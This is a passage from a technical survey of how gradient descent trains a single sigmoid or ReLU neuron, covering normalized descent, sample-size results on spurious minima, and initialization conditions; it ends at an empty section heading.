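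Hazan and colleagues asked which non-convex losses it can minimize. They trace the method to a 1984 paper by Yurii Nesterov, whose answer was quasi-convex losses. A differentiable loss F is quasi-convex if, at any w, ⟨∇F(w), u − w⟩ ≤ 0 for every point u with a lower loss, so moving from w towards a better point never increases the loss at first. This is equivalent to the earlier definition, and the ridge between (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows that a sigmoid neuron's loss can violate it.

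Normalized gradient descent doesn't need the condition for every better point, only for points close to the minimizer. Given a target accuracy ε and a constant κ, a loss is strictly locally quasi-convex at w, with respect to v, if at least one of the following holds:

- F(w) − F(v) ≤ ε, so the student is already good enough.
- The gradient at w is not zero, and ⟨∇F(w), u − w⟩ ≤ 0 for every u within distance ε/κ of v.

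A larger κ makes the condition weaker and the convergence bound worse. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2020), in *On the α-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model*, prove that, when w is more than ε/κ away from v, the inequality in the second condition is equivalent to

⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (ε/κ) ‖∇F(w)‖

In other words, a student that is not yet good enough must be able to move a distance of at least ε/κ directly against the gradient before it stops getting closer to the teacher.

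The convergence proof takes a few lines. Suppose that v minimizes F, that the condition holds everywhere, and that the loss is still more than ε above its minimum after each of the first T steps. Write ĝ for the normalized gradient. A step changes the squared distance to v as follows:

‖w_(t+1) − v‖² = ‖w_t − v‖² − 2η⟨ĝ, w_t − v⟩ + η²

The point u = v + (ε/κ)ĝ lies within ε/κ of v, so ⟨ĝ, u − w_t⟩ ≤ 0, which rearranges to ⟨ĝ, w_t − v⟩ ≥ ε/κ. With η = ε/κ, each step therefore reduces the squared distance from w_t to v by at least ε²/κ² while the loss is more than ε above the minimum. The squared distance cannot become negative, so after T ≥ κ²‖w₁ − v‖²/ε² steps, at least one visited point has a loss within ε of the minimum.

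### The constant for a sigmoid neuron

Hazan and colleagues prove that a logistic neuron's squared error satisfies the condition with κ = e^W for every ε, if the labels are exact, the inputs have length at most 1, and the teacher's and student's weights each have length at most W. The slope σ' is at least e^(−W)/4 on the student's pre-activations, so the inner-product identity implies that ⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ is at least 2e^(−W) times the mean squared error. The gradient's length is at most ½, so replacing v by any point within εe^(−W) of v changes the inner product by at most ½εe^(−W). The inner product therefore stays positive whenever the error is more than ε.

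This holds only for weights of length at most W, so the algorithm has to shrink the weight vector back to length W whenever a step makes it longer. The user must also choose W and ε in advance, since the step size depends on both.

A student that starts at distance 5 from a teacher of length 1 has weights of length up to 6. The theorem's bound for reaching a mean squared error of 0.02 is then e¹² × 25/0.02², or about ten billion steps, while the bound for plain gradient descent is 7,900. Most of the difference arises because the proof bounds the gradient's length by ½, although the gradient is much shorter on a plateau. If we use the earlier inequality ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ L²B²⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ instead, normalized gradient descent with a suitable step size also needs at most about 7,900 steps. This is no better than the bound for plain gradient descent, so the theory does not show that normalizing speeds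 up the training of a sigmoid neuron in general.

Normalizing multiplies the whole gradient by a single number, while the matching loss removes σ' from each input's term separately, which also changes the gradient's direction. Suppose the teacher is (2, −1), the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the student is at (−6, 8). On (1, 0), the student's pre-activation is −6 and its output is off by 0.88, but the sigmoid's slope there is only 0.0025. On (1, 1), the output is off by only 0.15, but the slope is 0.105. The second input therefore contributes most of the squared loss's gradient despite its smaller error, and the downhill direction points about 82° away from the teacher. For the matching loss, the angle is about 37°. Normalizing the squared loss's gradient makes the step longer but leaves the angle at 82°.

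This problem does not arise with a single input, because the gradient can only point towards the teacher or away from it. The method therefore helps most when saturation shrinks all the important contributions by a similar factor.

### Why the batches have to be large

Stochastic gradient descent can minimize a convex loss with one random example per step, because the errors in the individual steps average out. This no longer works when each gradient is normalized. Rare examples with large gradients lose their influence, so the average of the normalized gradients may point in a different direction from the average gradient.

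Hazan and colleagues prove this with a loss in one variable x. With probability 1 − ε, a random example has the loss −½εx, which pushes x gently to the right. With probability ε, it has the loss (1 − ½ε)max(x + 3, 0), which pushes x strongly to the left when x is above −3. The average loss has its minimum at −3 and rises to the right of it with slope ½ε. Before each step, the algorithm averages the gradients of a minibatch, a small random group of examples. If ε = 0.1 and each minibatch has 0.2/ε = 2 examples, both push x to the right with probability 0.81, and the algorithm then takes a full step to the right. Starting at 0 with steps of 0.1, it has less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of ever getting within ε of the lowest loss.

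Larger minibatches fix this. If the size is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm reaches a loss within 3ε of the minimum with high probability, in the same number of steps as before. For a logistic neuron with noisy labels, the minibatch size they prove sufficient also contains the factor e^(2W)(W + 1)², but it does not grow with the number of inputs. Their proofs show that minibatches of size 0.2/ε can fail and that those of order 1/ε² are enough, but not where in between the true requirement lies.

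They also tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons on the squared loss, using minibatches of 100. Normalized descent used a constant step size of 0.1. Ordinary minibatch descent and Nesterov's accelerated method, with a momentum of 0.95, used step sizes that started at 0.01 and slowly decreased. Normalized descent did about as well as the accelerated method, and ordinary descent was slower. Larger minibatches improved normalized descent considerably, as the theory predicts. Since the network used ReLU neurons, the experiment doesn't test whether normalizing helps a saturated sigmoid.

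## 2016 to 2018: from infinite data to a finite noisy sample

Classification labels are often binary and noisy. Suppose each label is 1 with probability σ(v·x) and 0 otherwise. No finite weights fit even one such label exactly, so the 1995 theorem does not apply to any such training set. The population loss still has v as its only stationary point, but training uses the empirical loss, which could have other minima.

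The training sets with exponentially many minima don't answer the question either. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) notes that those single-neuron examples concern arbitrary finite data sets, where the inputs and labels can be chosen to conflict. Random labels conflict only by chance, and the conflicts should average out as the sample grows. The question is how many examples that takes.

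### One weight and a random sample

Take a neuron with one weight, a teacher with v = 2, and inputs 1 and −1 that occur equally often. Since σ(−w) = 1 − σ(w), an example with input −1 and label y has the same error as one with input 1 and label 1 − y. We can therefore treat every input as 1 and every label as 1 with probability σ(2) = 0.881. If p̂ is the fraction of 1s among these labels, the empirical loss is

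F̂(w) = ½(σ(w) − p̂)² + ½p̂(1 − p̂)

This loss curve is the same as the one for an exact teacher with output p̂, raised by a constant. The noise moves the minimum but doesn't add another. With 100 examples, p̂ is typically off by about 0.03. The sigmoid's slope at the teacher is 0.105, so the best weight is typically off by about 0.3. With 10,000 examples, the best weight is typically off by about 0.03.

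With a small sample, the loss may also have no minimum. Ten examples all have the label 1 with probability 0.28, in which case the loss keeps falling as the weight grows. With 100 examples, the probability is about three in a million. If the teacher's weight is 5, only about one label in 150 is a 0, and a sample of 100 contains none about half the time. If the weight is 10, one label in 22,000 is a 0. The amount of data needed to make a 0 likely therefore grows exponentially with the teacher's weight, at least for these inputs.

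With many weights, the noise could create new minima as well as move the old one. Mei and colleagues proved that it almost never creates new ones if there are enough examples. They first work out the shape of the population loss with calculus, then show that the empirical loss has nearly the same gradient and Hessian everywhere in a large ball.

### Why the slopes have to match

Statisticians had long known that the values of the empirical loss approach those of the population loss as the sample grows. But closeness in value does not rule out spurious minima. Adding the ripple 0.001 sin(1000w) to a loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. On the one-weight sigmoid loss, whose slope never exceeds about 0.12, the ripple would create a local minimum about every 0.006 units of w.

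If the gradients are close, such ripples cannot occur. Suppose that the population gradient satisfies ⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ T‖w − v‖² for some positive T, as it does for a sigmoid neuron in a bounded region. Suppose also that the empirical gradient differs from it by a vector of length at most e, for every w in the region. Then

⟨∇F̂(w), w − v⟩ ≥ T‖w − v‖² − e‖w − v‖

The right side is positive whenever w is farther than e/T from v, so the empirical loss has no stationary points beyond that distance. Near v, the population loss is convex, with curvature of at least κ > 0 in every direction. If the two Hessians differ by less than κ there, the empirical loss is also convex in that region and has at most one minimum in it. So if e/T is also smaller than the radius of the convex region, the empirical loss has a single minimum.

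Mei and colleagues prove that both differences are small. For losses whose gradients and Hessians don't vary too wildly from example to example, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖∇F̂(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ τ√(C d log n / n)

for every w of length at most r at once, provided n ≥ C d log d. The number τ measures how much the gradient varies between examples, and C depends on r, τ and δ. The Hessians satisfy the same bound with τ² in place of τ.

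At one fixed w, the empirical gradient is an average of n independent vectors with d coordinates each, so its error is of order √(d/n). To extend this bound to every w in the ball, the proof uses a fine grid, which needs up to (3r/ε)^d points at spacing ε. The chance of a large error at any one point falls exponentially with n, so the bound can hold at all grid points at once when n exceeds d by a logarithmic factor. The gradient and Hessian change too little between grid points to matter.

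### Matching the stationary points

The same paper has a more general theorem for losses with several minima and saddles. A function is Morse if its Hessian is invertible at every stationary point, which makes each one isolated. Mei and colleagues need a version with numbers in it. A loss is (ε, η)-strongly Morse in the ball of radius r if

- its gradient is longer than ε on the boundary of the ball, and
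- wherever the gradient inside the ball has length at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least η in absolute value.

If the population loss has this property and n is at least a certain multiple of d log n, which grows as ε and η shrink, then the stationary points of the two losses pair up one to one. Paired points have the same number of downhill directions, so minima pair with minima and saddles with saddles. With somewhat more data, paired points are also within (2τ/η)√(C d log n / n) of each other.

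In the proof, the region where the population gradient is shorter than ε breaks up into separate pieces, each containing at most one stationary point. On the edge of a piece, the population and empirical gradients are so close that no weighted average of them is zero, and a theorem from topology then implies that both losses have the same number of stationary points inside. For example, with a single weight, if both losses have negative slope at the left end of an interval, positive slope at the right end, and positive curvature throughout, each has exactly one stationary point in the interval.

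### The theorem for one neuron

For labels that are 1 with probability σ(v·x), Mei and colleagues assume the following:

- The activation has a positive slope everywhere, and its first three derivatives are bounded.
- The inputs average to zero and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are at least as rare as for a Gaussian of some fixed width τ.
- The inputs span all directions, so that E[(u·x)²] is at least a fixed positive multiple of τ² for every vector u of length 1.
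- The student's weights stay in a ball of radius r around zero, and the teacher's weights have length at most r/3.
- The sample has n ≥ C₁ d log d examples.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical loss then has exactly one local minimizer ŵ in the ball, which is also the global minimizer there. Gradient descent with a small enough constant step size converges to ŵ geometrically from any start within 2r/3 of the teacher v. The minimizer ŵ lies within C₂√(d log n / n) of v. The constants don't depend on n or d.

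The logistic function, tanh and erf all satisfy the first condition. Starting the student at zero always satisfies the condition on the starting point, because the teacher is at most r/3 away. Descent ends at ŵ rather than at v because the gradient at v is usually not zero on a finite sample. When the student is far from the teacher, the inner-product inequality implies that each step shrinks the distance to v by a constant factor. When the student is close, the proof uses the ordinary theory of convex functions.

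The sample size is close to the smallest possible, because no method can estimate v from fewer than d binary labels. The error is also within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate √(d/n). Restarting descent elsewhere in the ball to look for a better minimum is therefore pointless.

Mei and colleagues plot a case with two weights and n/d = 20, which means only 40 examples. The empirical loss of one random sample has the same overall shape as the population loss. This single draw in two dimensions illustrates the theorem but doesn't test how large the constant C₁ is.

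If most of the teacher's weights are zero, far fewer examples are enough. Suppose v has at most s₀ nonzero weights and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. Under further conditions on the inputs and activation, every stationary point lies close to v when n is of order s₀ log d, and there is only one local minimizer when n is of order s₀ log² d, even if d is much larger than n. Mei and colleagues did not prove that a fast algorithm reaches this minimizer.

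### Which condition the bad training sets break

The constructions from 1989 to 1995 break the assumption about the labels, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help. If we drew a million examples at random from Auer and colleagues' two conflicting examples, the average label on each input would stay about the same, and the labels would still conflict. The population loss for that pair has two minima, and in the exponential version the number of minima doubles with each added weight.

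Sontag and Sussmann's 125 examples fail in the same way. Five of their vectors force all five weights to be about 1.35. If a tanh teacher had those weights, and each label were drawn at random from −1 and 1 with a mean equal to the teacher's output, the vector (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1) would get the label 1 about once in 760,000 draws. In the training set, that vector has the label 1 all 45 times.

The ReLU example by Safran and Shamir breaks the assumption about the labels too, and ReLU itself violates the first condition.

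### How the constants grow

The theorem's constants depend on r, and the sample size the proof requires can grow very quickly with r. Let γ be the activation function's smallest slope between −s and s, where s is a fixed multiple of rτ. In the proof, T and the radius of the convex region are both proportional to γ². The gradient error must be smaller than a fraction of their product, which is proportional to γ⁴. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, the required sample size grows like 1/γ⁸. For the logistic function, γ is about e^(−s), so raising s by 1 multiplies the required sample size by e⁸, or about 3,000.

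This is far too pessimistic for many inputs. With standard Gaussian inputs and a weight vector of length 10, about 8% of the pre-activations still lie between −1 and 1, where the neuron is not saturated. The exponent 8 is a by-product of the proof, but some exponential growth is unavoidable under these assumptions. The one-weight case with inputs 1 and −1 satisfies them all and needs roughly e^v examples before the minimum reliably exists.

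### Small gradients imply small errors

A practitioner may not need a unique minimum if every point where gradient descent could stop is good enough. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, prove this for noisy teachers using a condition called gradient domination. It requires that for some μ and some α between 1 and 2,

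F(w) − F(v) ≤ μ‖∇F(w)‖^α

for every allowed w. If the gradient is small, the loss must then be close to its minimum.

For a neuron, this follows with α = 1 from the inequality ⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (2γ/L)(F(w) − F(v)), where L is the activation's largest slope and γ its smallest on the pre-activations that can occur. If all weight vectors have length at most B, then w − v has length at most 2B, and the condition holds with μ = LB/γ. For a logistic neuron with inputs of length at most 1, μ is about 5 when B = 2 and about 55,000 when B = 10. If the gradient has length 0.001, the excess loss is therefore at most about 0.005 when B = 2. When B = 10 the bound is about 55, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed ½.

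The learner has only the empirical gradient, so the proof again needs it to be close to the population gradient for all weights at once. Foster and colleagues avoid the grid, whose size depends on d. They give each example's gradient a random sign and bound how long the sum can be for any choice of weights. For a neuron, this bound splits into two simpler quantities, one of them the length of the random-sign sum of the inputs. The cross terms in that sum's squared length average to zero, so if each input has length at most R, the sum has length at most about R√n in any number of dimensions. Dividing by n gives a gradient error of order 1/√n, with no factor of d.

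Any algorithm that finds weights with a small empirical gradient therefore has a small excess loss:

excess loss ≤ μ‖∇F̂(w)‖ + C/√n

When the inputs are spread over all directions, a second bound uses the squared gradient and shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but its constant grows with the dimension d. Under the two bounds, reaching an excess loss of ε takes about 1/ε² or d/ε examples, whichever is smaller. For ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and 100d up to constants, so the first bound requires fewer examples when d is above about 100.

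The first bound also holds when there are more weights than examples. The minimizer cannot be unique then, but by the theorem all the minima in the allowed region predict well. To keep gradient descent inside that region, Foster and colleagues add a penalty proportional to ‖w‖². They prove that every stationary point of the penalized loss has an excess loss of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

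GLMtron, which drops the slope from the update, needs the same 1/ε² examples but doesn't require a lower bound on the slope. Foster and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their analysis could do without one. Their result still shows that ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss can match GLMtron's dependence on ε when B and R are moderate.

The dimension-free bound depends on the loss being smooth. For a ReLU applied to −y(w·x), the loss of the classical perceptron, there are inputs for which the gradient error must grow with the dimension. The gradient jumps whenever w·x changes sign, so moving w slightly can change many examples' gradients at once.

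### Counting minima when data and weights grow together

Mei and colleagues' result requires n to be larger than d by a factor of log d. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers the case where n/d approaches a fixed number α as both grow, for example five or ten examples per weight. The gradient error then no longer tends to zero, so the analysis requires a different tool.

Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of zeros of a random function. With one weight, the formula integrates, over all w, the probability density that the slope is zero at w times the average size of the curvature there. With d weights, the determinant of the Hessian replaces the curvature, and counting only points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue gives the expected number of minima. For Gaussian inputs,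 they bound the exponential rate at which this number grows or shrinks with n, separately for minima with different properties, such as distance from the teacher.

If the expected number of minima of some type shrinks exponentially, a random sample almost never has any, because the probability of having at least one is at most the expected number. But the expected number can grow exponentially even when a typical sample has no minima. For example, if one sample in e^n had e^(2n) minima and the others had none, the expected number would be e^n. Asgari and colleagues therefore warn that a positive growth rate doesn't show that bad minima are common.

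Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, apply the bound to non-convex losses that depend on the weights only through w·x. They give conditions under which, once α exceeds a constant, the number of minima doesn't grow exponentially and all the minima in a bounded region have nearly the same loss and distance from the teacher. When the population loss has one minimizer, these conditions typically hold for large enough α, which removes the factor of log d. The theorem still allows more than one minimum, although Montanari and Saeed expect only one.

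Their worked example is robust regression, where the neuron has no activation and the loss is Tukey's. This loss behaves like the squared error for small errors but is constant beyond a cut-off, so it has flat regions like those of a sigmoid neuron. In simulations with 200 weights, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each data set. All the runs ended at the same point when the number of examples per weight was above a threshold, about five at one noise level, and at very different points when it was below. The location of the threshold is a conjecture, and their proof needs more examples per weight. Far from the teacher, where the loss is flat, there may be other minima with a much higher loss.

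The theorem doesn't cover random labels of 0 and 1, because it assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the teacher's pre-activation, and a label that jumps from 0 to 1 violates this assumption. For such labels, the relevant guarantee is still the one from Mei and colleagues, which requires n ≥ C₁ d log d.

Two related papers count stationary points for other single-neuron problems. Tsironis and Moustakas (2025), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, compute the average number of stationary points for a perceptron when the coordinates of the Gaussian inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) treats phase retrieval, the problem of recovering v from labels that depend only on the size of v·x, not its sign. The activation is not increasing, so the inner-product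 argument fails even for the population loss. The paper's bound on the number of minima still proves that the landscape becomes simple in some regimes.

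## 2020 and 2021: which inputs and activations let random starts succeed

Mei and colleagues assume that the activation has a positive slope everywhere, which rules out ReLU. In 2020 Yehudai and Shamir asked which weaker conditions on the inputs and the activation are enough for gradient descent to succeed. With exact labels and a non-decreasing activation, small gradient steps still never move the student further from the teacher. But a ReLU student can stop moving while far from the teacher, so its success can depend on the random starting weights.

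### Inputs that add nothing to the gradient

If a ReLU student's pre-activation on an input is negative, σ' is zero there, so the input adds nothing to the gradient, however wrong the output is. Yehudai and Shamir built an input distribution that exploits this. Suppose each of the d starting weights is drawn independently, as in most standard initializations. They use one input per coordinate, either the unit vector along that axis or its negative, and choose the sign so that the starting pre-activation is positive with probability at most ½. The d inputs are equally likely. Each teacher weight is 1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign chosen so that the teacher outputs 1/√d on every input.

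Each weight affects only one input. If the pre-activation on that input starts out negative, the weight never changes and the student always outputs 0 there, which adds 1/(2d²) to the loss. With very high probability, at least a quarter of the weights are stuck like this, so the loss never falls below 1/(8d), a quarter of the 1/(2d) loss of a neuron that always outputs 0. The result holds for gradient descent, SGD and gradient flow, and changes little if each input is spread into a small cloud.

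The theorem states that the probability of failure is at least 1 − exp(−d/4). Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, gives only 1 − exp(−d/8), but the conclusion is the same. With d = 100 inputs, the chance of avoiding the trap is at most about four in a million even under the weaker bound.

The 1995 theorem still applies because the labels are exact, but it allows the loss to stay constant along a line away from the teacher. A stuck student is on such a flat stretch. A logistic student would reach the teacher from any start.

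*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that two examples can be enough to trap a ReLU student that starts with one pre-activation slightly negative and the other slightly positive. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 2), both with label 1, which the weights (1, 1) fit exactly. A student at (−0.1, 0) has pre-activations of −0.1 and 0.1, so only the second input affects the gradient. The student moves along (−1, 2), making the pre-activation on (1, 0) even more negative. It ends up at (−0.28, 0.36), where it fits the second example but outputs 0 on the first.

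Inputs can also switch off during training. Lee, Sim and Ye (2022), in *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks*, give a condition that prevents this. The weights at which the pre-activation on an input x is zero form a plane, and the teacher's distance from this plane is its output on x divided by the length of x. If x starts out active and the student starts closer to the teacher than the plane is, the student never reaches the plane, because its distance to the teacher never increases. A student that starts at zero does not meet this condition. Very small starting weights still help when no input has a negative coordinate and all labels are positive, because each active example then raises the pre-activations on the others or leaves them unchanged. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches the global minimum from such small starts, but their proof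 covers only neurons with two weights.

### Periodic activations

Well-behaved inputs are not enough either. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studied teachers with periodic activations, such as a cosine. A student and teacher that both compute cos(2πw·x), with standard Gaussian inputs, show the problem. Averaging the squared residual gives a loss in which the teacher's position appears only through the term

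−½(e^(−2π²‖w − v‖²) + e^(−2π²‖w + v‖²))

At a distance of 1 from the teacher, the first exponential is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the student's gradient contains almost no information about where v is unless the student starts very close to v or −v. The loss has no minima other than v and −v, so the only obstacle is that the loss is flat.

Shamir proves a general version for activations with period 1 and Gaussian inputs. If the teacher's weights have length 2r and a random direction, then at any fixed student weights the variance of the gradient across teachers is at most of order exp(−c·min(d, r²)) for some constant c > 0. The result also covers students that are larger networks. Normalizing the gradient would not help in practice, because it would require an extremely precise estimate of a tiny vector. Even exponentially small noise makes the path of a gradient method independent of the teacher's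 weights for exponentially many steps.

Yehudai and Shamir summarize this as applying to any periodic activation with slope at most 1 and a teacher of length 1. Because the exponent is min(d, r²), the teacher's length also has to be large compared with the period. For example, Wu plots the loss for σ(z) = sin(kz) with Gaussian inputs along the line from zero weights to a teacher of length 1. With k = 1 the loss falls all the way to the teacher, and a bad local minimum first appears at k = 2.

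Other algorithms don't necessarily do better. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) consider cosine neurons with frequency at least 2√d and a little label noise, at least an inverse power of d. They prove that any polynomial-time algorithm for learning them would yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that underlie some modern cryptography. If the noise is almost zero, below roughly exp(−d³), a method based on lattice reduction learns the neuron from only d + 1 examples by working out which period of the cosine each label came from and then solving linear equations for v.

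Sigmoids are increasing, so none of this applies to them. Yehudai and Shamir exclude periodic functions by requiring that the activation never decrease, which still allows ReLU.

### Inputs spread over every plane

The ReLU construction fails because its inputs occupy a few isolated points. Yehudai and Shamir therefore require the inputs to be spread out, but only in two dimensions at a time. For any student w different from v, the inputs projected onto the plane containing both weight vectors must have density at least β at every point within distance α of the origin. The activation must never decrease, and its slope must be at least γ between 0 and 2α. Standard Gaussian inputs meet the spread condition with the same α and β in any number of dimensions.

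Suppose the teacher has length 1, the student has length at most 2, and the angle between them is at most π − δ. Their main inequality is then

⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (α⁴βγ²/(8√2)) · sin³(δ/4) · ‖w − v‖²

so the gradient always has a component that points away from the teacher and is at least proportional to the distance. The proof starts from the 1995 identity, which writes the left side as an average of non-negative terms. We can drop any of these terms and still have a lower bound, so we keep only the inputs whose projection has length at most α and on which both pre-activations are positive.

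On these inputs both pre-activations lie between 0 and 2α, where the slope is at least γ, so each remaining term is at least γ²((w − v)·x)², as in the proof for activations with a positive slope everywhere. The projections we kept fill a slice of a disc of radius α. The slice's angle, π minus the angle between the two weight vectors, is at least δ. Since the density is at least β, only the integral of ((w − v)·x)² over the slice is left to bound. Yehudai and Shamir bound it from below by fitting two small rectangles inside the slice, which gives the factor sin³(δ/4)/(8√2).

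When the student points exactly away from the teacher, no input activates both neurons and the slice disappears, so the bound needs the angle condition. For ReLU with Gaussian inputs and an angle of at most 90°, the best choice of α gives the bound a constant of only 0.0017, while the true constant close to the teacher is ½. But the bound's constant doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

A sigmoid doesn't need the angle condition, because its slope is positive on both sides of zero and we can keep the whole disc. If the student and the teacher both have length at most R, the same steps give

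⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (π/4) α⁴βγ² ‖w − v‖²

where γ is now the smallest slope between −Rα and Rα. Sigmoid students already converge from every start when the inputs are bounded and span the space, so the benefit is in the rate and in covering unbounded inputs. For a logistic neuron with Gaussian inputs, setting α to 2.4/R makes the constant about 0.024/R⁴ when R is large. Doubling the weights divides this by 16. In the earlier bound for bounded inputs, increasing the length by just 1 divided the constant by about 7. The bound in R⁴ is better for long weight vectors because it uses the inputs nearly perpendicular to the weights, on which the neuron isn't saturated.

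### Starting on the teacher's side

To use the inequality for ReLU, we have to show that the student never points away from the teacher. Yehudai and Shamir do this by starting the student less than 1 away from a teacher of length 1. Any such student has length below 2 and makes an angle of less than 90° with the teacher. By the inequality, the distance then shrinks, so the student stays in this region and converges geometrically.

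A random start satisfies this condition about half the time. Expanding the square gives

‖w − v‖² = 1 − 2w·v + ‖w‖²

so the start is close enough if w·v is larger than ½‖w‖². When the weights are tiny, ‖w‖² is negligible, and the condition is nearly the same as w·v > 0, which has probability one half. If each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2), the probability is at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). With 100 weights and τ = 0.001, this is 0.475.

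Restarting makes this less of a limitation. If each start succeeds with probability 0.475, ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.0016, and we can easily recognize the successful runs by their loss. *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* (2022), which allows a bias and labels that no neuron fits exactly, also notes that repeated starts can raise a small probability of success to 0.99.

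Yehudai and Shamir prove a similar result for SGD, with a long argument that random steps are unlikely to take the student out of the safe region. Frei and colleagues show that no small SGD step increases the student's distance to the teacher, which simplifies that part of the proof because the student can't leave the region.

For gradient descent, the inputs can be unbounded as long as the average of ‖x‖⁴ is finite. This result also extends the geometric rate for sigmoids to Gaussian inputs, for which Frei and colleagues had proved only a bound polynomial in 1/ε.

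### Inputs that favour no direction

For ReLU, Yehudai and Shamir raise the probability that a random start succeeds from one half to nearly one if the inputs are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating them doesn't change their distribution. Gaussian inputs with mean zero and equal variances have this property. The proof relies on the angle between student and teacher never growing under gradient flow.

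A symmetry argument shows why. In the plane that contains w and v, each input has an equally likely mirror image across the line through w. Both have the same pre-activation w·x, so the student's output and slope are the same on both. The input on v's side has a larger v·x, so the teacher's output on it is at least as high. The two inputs push the student in opposite directions at right angles to w, and the push towards v is at least as strong, so on average the student never turns away from v. This holds for any non-decreasing activation, including sigmoids.

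The student could still shrink to zero, which is the only other possible stationary point of the ReLU loss when the inputs are spread out. Yehudai and Shamir show that the length of w can't decrease once it is small enough, unless the student points almost exactly away from the teacher. If each starting weight is Gaussian with variance 1/d, then with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially in d, the student has length at most 2 and is at most 135° from the teacher. From such a start, it converges geometrically. The student fails only if it starts exactly opposite the teacher and moves straight to the origin, which has probability zero under a random start.

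### When the angle grows

This proof does not extend to all inputs, because the angle can grow during training. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent on two-dimensional Gaussian inputs with unit variance and mean (0, 1). The teacher was (1, 0), the step size was 0.001, and the starting points were (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0). All three runs reached the teacher, but the angle increased at first and appeared to take every value between 0 and 180°.

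For example, when the student starts at (−1, 1), its second weight raises its output on most inputs because the second input coordinate has mean 1. Gradient descent quickly lowers this weight, which falls about 1.8 times as fast as the first weight rises. The student therefore gets closer to the teacher while turning towards the negative horizontal axis, the direction opposite the teacher.

This blocks the easy proof because the factor sin³(δ/4) is zero at an angle of 180°. A proof for these inputs can't rely on the angle staying below some limit, since no such limit exists. The experiment doesn't suggest that training fails, and Yehudai and Shamir left a high-probability guarantee for such inputs as an open problem. For a sigmoid, the bound over the whole disc holds at every angle, so the angle doesn't matter here.

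### A bias creates a region of flat minima

With a bias, the ReLU student computes max(0, w·x + b). The bias acts as a weight on a constant input, which has no spread, so the theorem above doesn't apply. The student can also output 0 on every input, which happens if all the inputs have length at most c and b ≤ −c‖w‖. Its gradient is then zero. Vardi and colleagues prove that these weights form a cone of flat local minima, all with the same loss as a neuron with zero weights. For inputs whose density is bounded below on their whole range, they show that the only stationary points outside this cone are the teacher and possibly the origin.

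A random start can land in the cone, where a ReLU student never moves. If every weight and the bias are uniform between −1 and 1, and the inputs are uniform in a ball of radius ε, this happens with probability at least ½ − ε√d, because a negative bias outweighs such small inputs. With d = 100 weights and ε = 0.01, the probability is at least 0.4. Without the bias, gradient flow succeeds with probability 1 on the same inputs. A logistic student with a bias between −1 and 1 has a slope of at least about 0.19 on all of these inputs, so it converges, though slowly because the inputs are tiny.

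Starting the bias at zero, as deep-learning software often does, doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. If the teacher's bias is so negative that it fires only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball, then for about half of all starting directions, no input activates both the student and the teacher. The student's gradient then doesn't depend on the teacher's direction, and gradient flow ends at a spurious minimum. For uniform inputs, the loss there is exponentially small in d because the teacher's output is nearly always 0. The loss can be large if half of the inputs lie in the cap.

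Vardi and colleagues avoid the cone by tracking the loss instead of the angle. Every point in the flat region has the same loss, F(0). Gradient descent with a small enough step never increases the loss, so a student that starts with a loss below F(0) never enters the region. They prove that such a student converges geometrically to the teacher if the inputs are bounded and not too concentrated in any thin slab.

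Small random weights with a zero bias usually have such a loss. Expanding the square gives

F(w) = F(0) + ½E[σ(w·x)²] − E[σ(w·x)σ(v·x)]

As the student gets shorter, the positive term shrinks with the square of its length, but the negative term shrinks only in proportion to its length. A short enough student therefore has a loss below F(0), the loss of the zero neuron, whenever some inputs activate both neurons. For Gaussian inputs and a teacher of length 1 without a bias, the student's length must be under 2/π, or about 0.64, if it is at 90° to the teacher, and under about 0.1 at 135°. Angles above 135° are exponentially rare in high dimensions, so a short enough random start succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially in the dimension d.

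The theorem requires that the inputs, apart from the constant one, be spread over every plane and that the teacher's bias not be too negative. Without a bias, the same argument raises the success probability for general spread inputs from near one half to near one. The argument avoids the problem of the growing angle because the angle plays no role after the start. For very negative biases, *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) notes that the zero neuron is already a reasonable approximation, and proposes a different algorithm for noisy labels because gradient descent can fail.

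A bounded sigmoid problem needs none of this. If the original inputs don't all lie on one plane, the inputs still span the space after the constant input is added, so the earlier convergence proof applies unchanged. A sigmoid student that starts with a very negative bias can learn slowly at first, as in the one-input example that started at −10, but it doesn't get stuck.

### Activations that dip below zero

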